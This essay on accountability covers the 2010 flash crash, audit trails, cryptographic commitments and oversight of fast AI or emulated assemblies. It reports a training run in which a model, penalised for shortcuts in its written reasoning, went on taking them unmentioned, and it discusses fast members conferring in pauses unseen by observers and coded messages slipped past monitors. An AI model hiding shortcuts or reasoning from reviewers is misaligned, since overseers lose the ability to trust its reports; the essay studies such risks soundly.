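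Most of these studies used students, and the few with professionals found weaker or different effects. INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000) reports an experiment by J. Edward Russo and colleagues on auditors and salespeople. Both groups distorted new information to favour whichever option was already ahead. Accountability reduced the distortion a little among the salespeople and not at all among the auditors. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. When held accountable, they sometimes emphasised information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

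### Judging the method or the result

A later review can examine how officials reached a decision or how the decision turned out. Psychologists call the first process accountability and the second outcome accountability. Process accountability does not require process transparency, since officials can describe their method to a reviewer without letting anyone watch them use it. The reviewer then has to decide whether the description is true.

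For a long time, most of the evidence favoured judging people on how they made a decision rather than on its results. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, participants had put a company's money behind a product that then did badly. Those who expected to be judged on how well they had made their decision were less inclined to keep funding the product than those who expected to be judged on the outcome. Someone judged by results has a reason to keep a failing project alive, because it might still recover and prove him right.

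A much longer experiment complicated this advice. Researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different forms of accountability in a ten-month tournament for predicting world events. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy predicted better than those held accountable for their method, and the gap grew over time. Those held accountable for their method were better at passing on useful knowledge. Holding forecasters accountable for both kept some of the advantages of each.

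Unlike many officials, the forecasters made many predictions and soon found out which were right, so they could learn from their mistakes and reviewers could distinguish skill from luck. A central bank gives reviewers a moderately long series of decisions to judge, though economists still argue about what would have happened at a different interest rate. A constitutional convention makes one set of decisions, and the results may take decades to appear.

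After American intelligence agencies failed to predict the attacks of September 2001 and wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, many people demanded greater accountability from analysts. *Intelligence Analysis (2011)*, a volume from the US National Academies, warns that accountability will not solve every problem and recommends testing reforms in controlled field trials first. Analysts judged only on their method can follow every required step and still be wrong, and those judged only on results may be blamed for bad luck. When results are slow or ambiguous, a reviewer can judge little except the method, and so needs a record of the deliberation that the analysts could not have edited afterwards.

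## Machine processes already too fast to watch

Reviewers already need tamper-proof records to judge some machines. By 2010, computers placed most of the orders on American stock exchanges, and some reacted to price changes within thousandths of a second. Nobody watching the prices could follow which orders were moving them. When the market broke down for a few minutes that May, regulators had to work out what had happened from scattered records.

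### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, share prices were already falling because investors were worried about Greek government debt. According to the official report, quoted by TraderPlanet (2010), the main share indices were down more than 4 per cent when they dropped a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index had lost nearly 1,000 points. It ended the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of moments before, and some shares sold for a cent while others sold for $100,000.

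The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash. They traced it to the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2.32 pm a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. It had set its computer to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

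High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and then passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This raised the trading volume, so the company's program sold faster. From 2.41 pm, the futures price fell by more than 5 per cent in about four and a half minutes.

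Explaining the crash took almost five months. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the final ones to 30 September. Investigators could study the futures trading fairly easily because a single exchange held the records. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, they looked at about 250 firms that had traded the E-Mini between 2 and 3 pm and noticed one that only sold, from 2.32 to 2.51.

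Share trading was harder to reconstruct, because traders could send orders to many competing exchanges and private trading systems. Some exchanges kept detailed records of orders, but in different formats and with different gaps. Gary Gensler (2023), then chairman of the SEC, recalled that regulators had no readily available consolidated order data. Public price feeds showed completed trades, but investigators also need records of cancelled orders to explain a crash.

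### Disagreement over the cause

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, disputed the official account the day after it appeared. It said that the seller's contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of that day's E-Mini volume, and that more than half of them were sold while the price was rising again. Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, later found that the high-frequency traders had not changed their trading pattern when prices fell. This makes them less likely to have set off the crash, though their usual trading may still have made it worse.

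In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who had traded from his parents' house in west London. The official report did not mention him. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, to mislead other traders about where prices are heading. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

Economists still disagree about how much Sarao contributed to the crash. He had used the same technique on many days without causing one, and he switched off his main program shortly before the steepest part of the fall. His orders had been in the exchange's records since the day he placed them, but the authorities pursued him only after another trader who had studied the data tipped them off. The records made it possible to hold him to account five years later, once somebody knew what to look for.

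### Halting first and asking later

At 2.45 pm and 28 seconds, the futures exchange's computers stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When it resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The computers could stop trading before anyone understood what was happening because they only had to detect that the next trades would move the price too far.

The stock exchanges had also adopted circuit breakers, rules that stop all trading after a large fall, following the crash of 1987. On 6 May the Dow fell by a little over 9 per cent, which was less than the 10 per cent needed to trigger them. Regulators therefore added halts for individual shares. Since 2013, a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down has kept each share's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. For the largest companies, the band is 5 per cent in either direction for most of the day. If the price stays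 at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

Halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times. Many halts involved funds that hold a basket of shares, and traders struggled to price a fund when they could not trade some of the shares in it. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On the rule's fourth day, trading ended within half an hour, apparently because investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them from selling. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

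These rules also depend on the price, a number that a computer can check as fast as the market moves. A debate has no such number, so an automatic halt in an assembly would have to depend on something cruder, such as the time elapsed or the kind of decision under discussion.

### A record of every order

A halt gives people time, but it does not show who caused the problem. Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed Rule 613, which it adopted in 2012. The rule required the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks every order for an American share or option from origin to execution or cancellation. They reported that it was fully in place in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

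Brokers report each day's orders by the following morning, so regulators cannot use the audit trail to intervene in a crash that lasts minutes. They can use it afterward to hold people accountable. Only regulators can search it, so the public has no direct view of the orders.

According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the original plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the audit trail took in 154 trillion in 2024. In 2016 the SEC estimated that running it would cost about $55.8 million a year. The initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million, though InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* reports that savings cut the forecast to about $196 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the 2016 estimate.

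Even this database would have explained only part of the flash crash, because it covers shares and options but not futures, where the regulators thought the crash began. Its timestamps are also imprecise. A recent SEC proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). The clocks of two firms that both comply could therefore differ by a tenth of a second, long enough for a fast computer to react to a price change many times. Investigators may not be able to tell which of the two firms acted first, even if an exchange can tell which order reached it first.

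### Privacy and the courts

The audit trail mostly records people who have done nothing wrong. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty* calls it one of the most intrusive surveillance programmes in finance. Critics also fear that its data could be stolen. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) quotes the head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, who called the trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information".

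The SEC has gradually relaxed its demands for personal data. In 2020 it let the exchanges leave out social security numbers and full dates of birth, and in 2025 the names and addresses of individual American investors. In January 2026 it made these exemptions permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the details they had already collected. Regulators who find a suspicious order now have to use older systems to identify the customer, which takes longer, but a thief who broke into the database would learn less.

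As of early December 2026 the audit trail is still running, but its future is unsettled. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 plan for funding it but left the database intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). Opponents want to go further, and the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) argues that Congress never authorised the system.

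In March 2026 the SEC adopted a temporary replacement that splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange and the two brokers (FindKnowDo, *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities are challenging this plan in the same court, and *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) supports them.

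On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the database itself with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would still have to report much the same information. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the SEC has not said when it will make a final decision.

### Sealing a record so that others can check it

When a broker sends an order to an exchange, both report it to the audit trail, so regulators can compare the two reports and notice if one is missing. A closed committee usually keeps the only record of its debate, so it could rewrite that record before release without outsiders being able to tell.

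Cryptography offers a partial remedy. A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, often 64 characters long. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files that have the same one. A committee can therefore add a random number to its record when it decides, and publish only

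fingerprint = H(record, random number)

where H is the hash function. Years later it releases the record and the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the result matches, the committee has not changed the record since it published the fingerprint.

The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the record. If the record contained only the yes or no votes of twelve named members, there would be 2¹², or 4,096, possible records, and an outsider could compute the fingerprint of every one in an instant and see which matched. Including a long random number creates far too many possibilities to try.

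*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues, 2017) compares a cryptographic commitment to a sealed document that a third party keeps safe. It argues that publishing a computer program is neither necessary nor sufficient to make the program accountable for decisions such as who receives a visa.

One of their examples is the annual US lottery for immigrant visas. Even if officials published the lottery program, applicants could not tell whether officials had used it, or had run it repeatedly until a friend won. Officials could instead commit to the program beforehand and draw its random numbers in a way they could not control alone. They could then give applicants a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that a statement is true which reveals nothing else about the underlying data. Here, the proof would show that the committed program had produced the result, without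 exposing other applicants' details.

Kroll and colleagues check for what they call procedural regularity, which means that officials applied the same rule to everyone and chose it before seeing the cases. A bad rule could pass this check, even one that rejected every applicant born on a Tuesday. Deliberation is harder to verify than a lottery, because no fixed rule determines which arguments should persuade a member. An assembly could prove that it had counted its votes correctly, but not that anyone had seriously considered an objection.

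### Secret court orders

American judges can order telephone and internet companies to hand over customers' data. They often seal these orders and forbid the companies to tell anyone about them, so that suspects don't find out. Some orders stay sealed long after the investigation ends, and the public has little idea how many exist.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park, Shaar and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that would keep such orders secret but make them easier to check. A judge would post a commitment to each order on a public ledger. Investigators would post commitments to the requests they sent to companies, with zero-knowledge proofs that the requests matched the orders. An investigator who asked to search ten accounts when the judge had approved only one could not produce a valid proof. The companies would post commitments too. Courts could also compute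 and publish national totals without any court revealing its own figures. The researchers built a prototype and found that it was fast enough for the whole federal judiciary.

This offers more protection than a committee's fingerprint of its own minutes, because judges, investigators and companies each record part of the same process. Several of them would have to cooperate to hide an improper request. But if a company agreed to an investigator's informal request for data, neither would have to post anything, and the ledger would show no sign of it.

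### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

A fingerprint only shows that the record hasn't changed since the fingerprint was published. If Madison had been able, in September 1787, to publish a fingerprint for each day's notes of the Philadelphia convention, readers in 1840 could have told which days' notes he had later altered. But they could not have known whether he had written down what the delegates said, or left out an embarrassing exchange on the night it happened.

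Officials could also prepare several versions of a record, publish a fingerprint of each, and later reveal the most flattering one. A rule that allows only one numbered fingerprint per decision would prevent this. Officials might refuse to release the record when it was due, or claim to have lost the random number. The public would at least know that a record had existed, and could hold the refusal against them.

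Another risk of long delays is that hash functions can fail. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, once a standard function. A committee that seals its record for fifty years should therefore add a new fingerprint with a stronger function before the old one becomes unsafe.

None of these precautions can show that the members meant what they said. If they settled the matter at a pre-meeting and then acted out a debate, the fingerprint would still match the record of that debate.

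### Whether a machine's record shows its reasons

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they give an answer, and a reviewer could treat this text as the minutes of a machine's deliberation. If a company has committed to the model, its input and its random numbers, an auditor can in principle run the calculation again and confirm that it produces the same text. The minutes of a human meeting, such as the Philadelphia convention, cannot be checked this way. But even text that passes the check may omit something that influenced the answer.

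*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61 per cent, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated how much its behaviour had improved. A committee that moves its arguments to a pre-meeting misleads readers of its transcript in a similar way.

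The resemblance has limits. Officials who arrange a pre-meeting deliberately keep something from their future readers. A model can stop mentioning shortcuts without any plan to deceive, because training reinforces some outputs and discourages others. A pre-meeting also takes place in words, so someone who was there can describe it later, as Laurence Meyer did when he wrote about the Federal Reserve's Monday discussions. A model's unwritten reasons may never have existed as words, so researchers can look for traces of them in its internal calculations but cannot simply read them.

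The Federal Reserve began to publish what its members said but did not punish them for saying it, whereas in Google's case the penalty applied directly to the text. Publishing a model's reasoning, or having people read it, might therefore do much less damage than using it to decide what to penalise.

Later review can provide accountability only if it can lead to consequences, but if those depend on what a model admits in the record, the record may become less honest. Reviewers could try to penalise only the shortcut, after confirming it from other evidence such as the finished work. But if they inspect the work mainly when a model mentions a shortcut in its written reasoning, most penalties will still fall on models that admit to one.

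## Whether later review can replace real-time visibility in a fast body

Reviewers need time to read the record of a machine's work, and any penalties have to come while they still matter. Both conditions are hard to meet in an assembly that thinks a thousand times faster than its reviewers. No such assembly exists, so any conclusion about one is an inference from human committees and from writing about emulated and artificial minds.

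### A convention in under three hours

The factor of a thousand comes from *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy where emulated people do most of the work, typically at about 1,000 times human speed. He explained the estimate on the podcast *The Jim Rutt Show*. He guesses that such an economy would double in size about every month, and that an emulated mind would stay productive for about a subjective century before becoming too inflexible to compete. At 1,000 times human speed, a career lasts roughly as long as one doubling. Slower workers would see their jobs change before their careers were over.

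Hanson thinks the figure could be four times too high or too low. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom go further in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They think it likely that, with enough hardware, digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions.

| In the fast body | On an ordinary clock |
|---|---|
| One hour | 3.6 seconds |
| The Philadelphia convention (115 days) | 2.8 hours |
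| A US presidential term (four years) | 35 hours |
| The Federal Reserve's delay before it publishes transcripts (five years) | 44 hours |
| A career of one century | 36.5 days |

Even a much smaller speedup would strain institutions that run on fixed schedules. The 2025 essay *liberty by design* points out that if AI made society move 10 times as fast as it does now, a four-year presidential term would be like 40 years.

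Reading time is a worse bottleneck than the calendar. If an assembly ran a thousand times faster than a human one and talked continuously at 150 words per minute of its own time, it would produce 9 million words in an ordinary hour. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks, to read them all. Her first hour of reading would cover six seconds of that ordinary hour. Six hundred people could divide the text and finish within an hour, but each would know only a small piece of it, and another six weeks would have passed for the assembly.

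The Federal Reserve's five-year rule, scaled to a fast body, would release transcripts after 44 hours. By then, continuous debate would have produced nearly 400 million words, which would take about thirteen years to read full-time. Members might reasonably doubt that anyone would ever read the pages that name them.

### Deterring misconduct

People who can follow a debate live may deter misconduct, and they can stop a bad decision or supply facts the members lack. They may also learn from what they see and trust the assembly more. Whether later review would work as well depends on the benefit.

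Later review could deter misconduct as effectively as real-time visibility if officials expected it, reviewers would find the misconduct in a complete record, and the punishment still mattered when it came. The Federal Reserve's members changed how they spoke when publication was five years away, so an audience can still have an effect after a delay of that length. If emulated officials felt about time as those members did, a review two days later could influence them too.

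Few inquiries finish within two days. The official report on the flash crash took almost five months. Even a 30-day review would deliver its findings 82 subjective years after the event.

Suppose that officials care 5 per cent less about a penalty for each subjective year they have to wait for it. The share of its weight that remains is

0.95^t, where t = 1,000 × (delay in ordinary days) ÷ 365

| Ordinary delay | Subjective delay | Weight left at 5% a year | Weight left at 1% a year |
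|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 weeks | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 87% | 97% |
| 1 week | 19 years | 37% | 82% |
| 30 days | 82 years | 1.5% | 44% |

To make up for a 30-day delay at the 5 per cent rate, the penalty would have to be nearly 70 times as severe. If reviewers caught only one offender in ten, it would have to be nearly 700 times as severe, and few penalties can be increased that much.

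The 5 per cent rate is only an illustration, since nobody knows how an emulated official would weigh a distant penalty. The last column shows how much the rate matters. Someone devoted to a cause might hardly discount the future at all, but the threat of dismissal can't deter even a patient official if her career will be over by then. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson estimates that emulated workers would have useful careers of perhaps a subjective century. An official who took a bribe ten years into such a career would be about 92 years into it when a 30-day inquiry reported, so dismissal would take away only her last eight years of work.

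A live broadcast would not shorten this delay much, because a human viewer would still have to find the misconduct, understand it and persuade somebody to act. Deterrence weakens because people are slow to judge the record, whether they receive it live or later.

### Stopping a bad decision

Later review can stop a bad decision only if the decision takes effect after the review or people can reverse it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of advanced AI, treats time as a separate condition of meaningful human control. Neither the authority to intervene nor independent oversight helps unless people can act while the outcome can still change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly argues that reviewing irreversible actions afterwards is not enough.

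If a decision waits for review, reviewers can stop it without having watched the debate, as American voters could in 1787 when the state conventions judged a finished text. A fast body might give the public a stronger veto than those voters had. Rejecting the Philadelphia draft would have meant months or years without a new constitution, but a fast assembly could repeat the whole convention in an afternoon. Voters who objected to one article could send the draft back and read a new version the next morning.

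This advantage has two drawbacks. The assembly could return draft after draft until voters were too tired to refuse. And by the time anyone objects after the vote, members will have defended their text for what felt to them like months. Like Tetlock's committed students, they may go on defending it, whereas an objection on the first day of the debate might have changed their minds.

Reversing a decision later is a poor substitute for waiting if the people it affects are also fast. If a company run by emulations followed a bad tax rule for one ordinary week, it would have nineteen subjective years of contracts based on that rule.

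### Hearing from outsiders

Bentham expected an open assembly to learn from people outside it. Later review could also allow this if the assembly collected outsiders' knowledge before debating, or treated its first decision as a draft and reopened the debate when comments came in.

Live contributions from ordinary people would be close to useless at full speed. If a farmer spent an hour writing to the assembly about a flaw in its irrigation plan, the letter would reach members six subjective weeks after they had discussed the plan. If members paused debate for a 60-day comment period but kept running at full speed, they would wait what felt like 164 years for it to end.

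Consulting people first avoids the wait but misses objections that nobody can foresee. A farmer may not realize she should tell the assembly about her drainage ditch until she sees the plan. A second round of consultation would catch such objections, but only if members were willing to start again. Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi found that participation matters more during drafting than at a final vote, which is a reason to insist on such rounds. A fast assembly could go through many of them in the time a human convention needs for one.

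### Teaching and reassuring the public

People can learn from a debate after it has ended, so teaching is the easiest function for later review to take over. Most readers of the *Federalist* essays had heard none of the Philadelphia debates. This works only if someone selects the important passages from millions of words and readers can trust the selection.

Later review may not replace real-time visibility, because a summary written after the vote can leave out the argument that settled it. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) argues for this reason that an explanation should be a record of the reasoning as it occurred, but people have no time to read a full record. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that AI could help citizens assess complicated questions with little effort. They add that even if an AI were honest, people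 would find it hard to verify this, and experts who had verified it might not persuade everyone else. Citizens could use different AIs, each checked by an authority they trusted. If those AIs agreed about what had happened in the debate, people who distrusted one another could still accept the same account.

People tend to follow a dispute more closely while they can still affect its outcome, so a debate that ended within hours would probably attract fewer readers than one that went on for months. No study of fast deliberation can confirm this, but a waiting period before ratification would at least give people a reason to read the debate.

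The school experiments by de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues suggest that later review could reassure people, because a careful explanation often did so nearly as well as an open debate. A fast body could explain its reasons within a minute of deciding. But the readers in those experiments had little reason to distrust the explanation, while people governed by minds they cannot follow might have plenty.

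Institutions can also reassure people falsely. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the human overseer of an AI system may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures she had no realistic chance of preventing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) objects similarly to putting a nominal human approver at the end of an automated process. A person who signs a thousand decisions a day may reassure the public without having checked any of them.

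### Officials without careers

Reputation can deter officials only if they have reputations to protect. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* observes that an AI system cannot currently lose a job or a professional licence, go to prison, or damage its reputation through misconduct as a person can. *liberty by design* adds that AI may work equally hard without incentives and need not fear the law.

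In the economists' models, the discipline effect and the conformity effect both come from career concerns. Without career concerns, Holmström's manager would not work harder when employers watched, and Prat's would have no reason to ignore his own analysis. If this carries over, an assembly of officials without careers could publish every word at once without making its members less candid or better prepared. The main argument for closed doors would disappear, though there would still be reason to withhold secrets that could help an enemy or injure somebody. But the assembly would not be accountable in Bovens's sense, because its members would face no consequences. Reviewers could still correct its decisions and replace its members.

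However, an AI official could still learn to conform, as a person with career concerns would, even if it doesn't care about its future. If developers use the reviews to decide which models to keep or how to train the next ones, they will favour behaviour that looks good to reviewers. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had this kind of effect.

Emulated people would remember human ambitions, but Hanson expects most of them to be "spurs", copies that last a few hours and then end or retire, with almost no career of their own. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) proposes holding the surviving copies of the same person responsible for what an ended copy did, so that they police one another to protect their shared reputation.

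Holmström's formula gives a rough idea of whether this would work. If people have already judged 999 copies of an official in similar tasks, one more result changes their estimate of her ability by only about a thousandth of the difference between that result and what they expected. But a thousand copies may depend on that estimate for their next jobs. The two effects could roughly cancel, leaving the group with about as much at stake as one newcomer, but only if each copy cares about the others as much as it cares about itself.

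A different problem is that copies may care too much about their group to fear personal punishment. Bostrom and Shulman warn of this in minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal, and suggest aiming sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created its members. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* likewise argues that responsibility should stay with people and institutions, according to what each controlled, knew and could have prevented.

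Such a rule would also solve much of the discounting problem. A developer or minister experiences a 30-day delay as 30 days, so at the 5 per cent rate the penalty keeps more than 99 per cent of its weight. But the minister can respond only by choosing and supervising the fast body better. Punishing her would make her another liability sponge if she had no means of doing so.

### Choosing officials by testing copies

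Emulation could make it easier to rely on careful selection instead of monitoring, the approach Mansbridge describes, because people could see how an official behaves before appointing her. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines putting copies of a saved mind through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, then giving the job to other copies of the same mind. Each would serve for a short time before a fresh copy replaced it, to stop their values from drifting. Drift is a serious worry at this speed because an assembly left unchecked for 30 days would experience 82 years, during which its values could change.

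Hanson objects to this approach in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. Copies that adapt to different tasks may not merge back into one mind, so a group that always restarts from a single version would lose much of what its members had learned. He also thinks that detecting changes in values could be expensive, and that selecting for extreme loyalty might make minds less agile. The loss of learning would be worse for an assembly than for most workplaces, because a member who returned to her saved state each evening would forget every argument that had changed her mind that day.

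Tests could also deter misconduct. In *The Age of Em*, emulated workers agree to let their employers sometimes put them in simulations they cannot tell from reality, and anyone who meets an unusual situation suspects a test. An official offered a bribe would have to consider whether the briber was an examiner who could dismiss her that same subjective day. This works best for dramatic temptations, because a committee that slowly stops listening to its minority would see nothing unusual and so would not suspect a test.

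### Making decisions wait

The simplest remedy is to let the assembly deliberate at its own speed but put its decisions into effect only after people have reviewed them. If a fast council writes building rules for a human city, the delay does little harm, because builders who wait 30 days for a new rule still get it much sooner than from most human legislatures.

A delay has very different effects if the citizens are as fast as the council. One day would leave them under a rule that everyone knows to be faulty for 2.7 subjective years, and 30 days would last most of their working lives. But people living at human speed might want the delay anyway. Bostrom and Shulman note that if wars and revolutions kept their historical frequency on a digital timescale, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. At one upheaval per subjective century and a speedup of 1,000, there would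 be about 800 in an 80-year life. The slow and the fast would therefore disagree about how long laws should wait, and there is no neutral timescale for settling the disagreement.

How the delay works also matters. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* distinguishes systems that let people override decisions from systems that block certain actions until a person approves them. The ability to override is nearly worthless in a fast body, because an action that takes a second is complete before anyone can object. If approval is required first, the action stays blocked while the reviewer is still reading.

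Required approval soon creates a queue. If the assembly made one decision per subjective day, reviewers would receive a thousand every ordinary day. *AI Agents Under EU Law* warns that organisations facing such a bottleneck are tempted to narrow what they review. It suggests software that traces which planned actions depend on one another, holds those that depend on an unapproved step and lets the rest continue. If a council's plan for a bridge were awaiting approval, for example, the order for its steel would wait too, while a new school timetable took effect. Someone would still have to decide which kinds of decision need approval, and an assembly that classified its own decisions could avoid review by calling them minor.

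### Slowing the debate

Alternatively, the assembly could slow down for its important sessions so that people could watch. Hanson expects emulations to change speed easily by moving to different hardware. In his scenario, subordinates briefly speed up to meet with a faster boss, and members of an assembly could similarly slow down for the public. Running slowly would also save money on hardware.

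If the world an assembly governs stays fast, meeting at human speed makes its citizens wait longer for decisions. Fast citizens would live through eleven months during an eight-hour session. As with the delay, this matters little when the citizens are human.

But fast minds could easily hold a pre-meeting. If members could return to full speed whenever nobody was speaking, a one-second pause would give them almost 17 minutes to confer. Viewers would see an ordinary debate with natural hesitations, while the real debate took place during the pauses. Viewers could therefore trust a slowed session only if inspectors controlled the hardware well enough to confirm that the members, and any copies of them, ran at the agreed speed throughout. Bostrom and Shulman think that societies of digital minds will need to govern what happens inside privately owned computers anyway, though they are mainly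 concerned with crimes against digital minds.

Slowing the members after a decision might deter misconduct more than slowing the debate would. If an official stopped running as soon as she had voted, and resumed only when reviewers had finished, a 30-day inquiry would take no time from her point of view. The penalty would seem to follow the offence immediately, so the delay would not weaken it as a deterrent. None of these writers proposes this, but it follows from their assumption that minds can change speed. Other members would have to serve in the meantime, and they would eventually have to stop as well.

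### Reading a sample

Reviewers who cannot read everything can read passages chosen at random. Six people reading without a break could cover 1 per cent of a continuous debate as fast as the assembly produced it. If evidence of misconduct appears in n separate places, the chance that a random 1 per cent sample includes at least one of them is about

1 − 0.99^n

If reviewers read a random 1 per cent of exchanges, they have a 1 per cent chance of seeing a single incriminating one. Their chance of seeing at least one rises to 63 per cent if there are a hundred, and to 95 per cent if there are three hundred. Sampling therefore works well for detecting habits, such as members routinely ignoring expert evidence, but is likely to miss a single corrupt bargain.

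The assembly should seal its record before anyone draws the sample, so that it cannot alter the chosen pages. Even then, a reader who opens a debate at random may not understand the significance of what she is reading. The remark "I can live with Tuesday's arrangement" would not show her what was agreed unless she had also read Tuesday's record.

### Reviewers who run at the same speed

If a reviewer worked as fast as the assembly, it could read everything in context and object before the vote. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI reviewers are cheap to add and could examine government actions that would otherwise get no review, leaving people free to concentrate on the hard cases. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) also says that machines should monitor continuously and flag what matters, while human institutions make the judgements about accountability.

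*liberty by design* describes such an arrangement in a story set in 2030. A sealed AI controlled by Congress examines every request the president makes to the government's AI systems. It keeps ordinary requests confidential and refers suspicious ones to a small committee of senators. When the president orders an investigation of a political rival, the AI flags the order, and the senators give it 10 billion tokens, or units of text, to follow the case. By law, Congress has as large a computing budget as the president. An auditor can also check whether any AI's saved inputs produce the outputs on file, which is how investigators in the story discover that somebody has fabricated evidence.

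Money would probably not be the main obstacle to reviewing a fast assembly's debates later. In the story, which can only illustrate the design, ten billion tokens cost about $10,000, so reading one ordinary hour of debate would cost something like $12. Emulated reviewers would cost more. Hanson expects the cost of running a mind to rise in proportion to its speed, so giving every member a personal reviewer would roughly double the cost of the assembly.

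Trust would be harder to obtain. People would see only the reviewer's report, and a reviewer trained in the same way as the officials might miss the same things. Shulman's proposal for enforcing treaties between distrustful states could be adapted. Each side contributes members to a joint monitoring team, and every member has an independent way to raise the alarm. In a parliament, each party could appoint its own fast reviewer, and any reviewer could suspend a decision until people had looked at it. A corrupt majority would then have to deceive or recruit every reviewer. But a hostile party could suspend everything, so the rules would need to penalize false alarms.

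Fast reviewers would also restore some of the effect an audience has on speakers. In her subjective time, an official would face questions within a day, though any final judgement reserved for people would still come decades later. The reviewer could suspend her at once and leave that judgement to people, just as a market halt stops trading before people review what happened.

### Questioning a saved copy

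Reviewers of human committees have to guess why members voted as they did. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, and that courts could use these copies to clarify what someone knew and intended. An inquiry could restart a copy of an official saved just before a vote and question that copy, even if the official had since served another eighty years and forgotten the matter.

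Reviewers could also rerun a debate after changing what a member had seen. Suppose a member voted to loosen a banking rule after a donor wrote to her, and her published reasons mention only economic growth. Reviewers could restart her from a copy saved before the letter arrived, withhold the letter, and run the debate again. If she voted against the change in most reruns, the letter probably mattered. No human institution can test so directly whether the stated reasons for a decision are the real ones. But small differences early in a debate can alter its course, so reviewers would have to rerun it many times to tell the letter's influence from chance.

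Saved copies of members would also make pre-meetings much harder to hide, since a copy made after a private conversation would contain a memory of it. Members who knew this might become guarded everywhere, because they would have no private place left to try out an idea.

Restarting an emulation to interrogate her is also a serious act if emulations are people. Hanson lists torture and exposed secrets among the reasons emulations would fear the theft of their minds. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, and that consent alone is not always enough protection. An official might agree on taking office that a court could question her copies, but a copy restarted for questioning might disagree.

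### Inspectors who forget

A closed session may contain military plans or personal details that no reviewer should remember. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector who has full access, reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards all memory of the inspection. Hanson describes a similar device called a "safe". Copies of a mind go inside, examine the secret and send out only a yes or no before they end.

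For a closed assembly, the inspector might read the record of a thousand-hour debate and report only whether members had kept to the purpose for which they met in secret. One copy of the inspector would need 600 subjective hours, or 36 ordinary minutes, to do this. Citizens would get their answer, and an enemy would learn almost nothing. Shulman adds that monitors' messages should be short and public, so that nobody can hide coded information in them. Bostrom and Shulman would let every party examine the inspector's source code.

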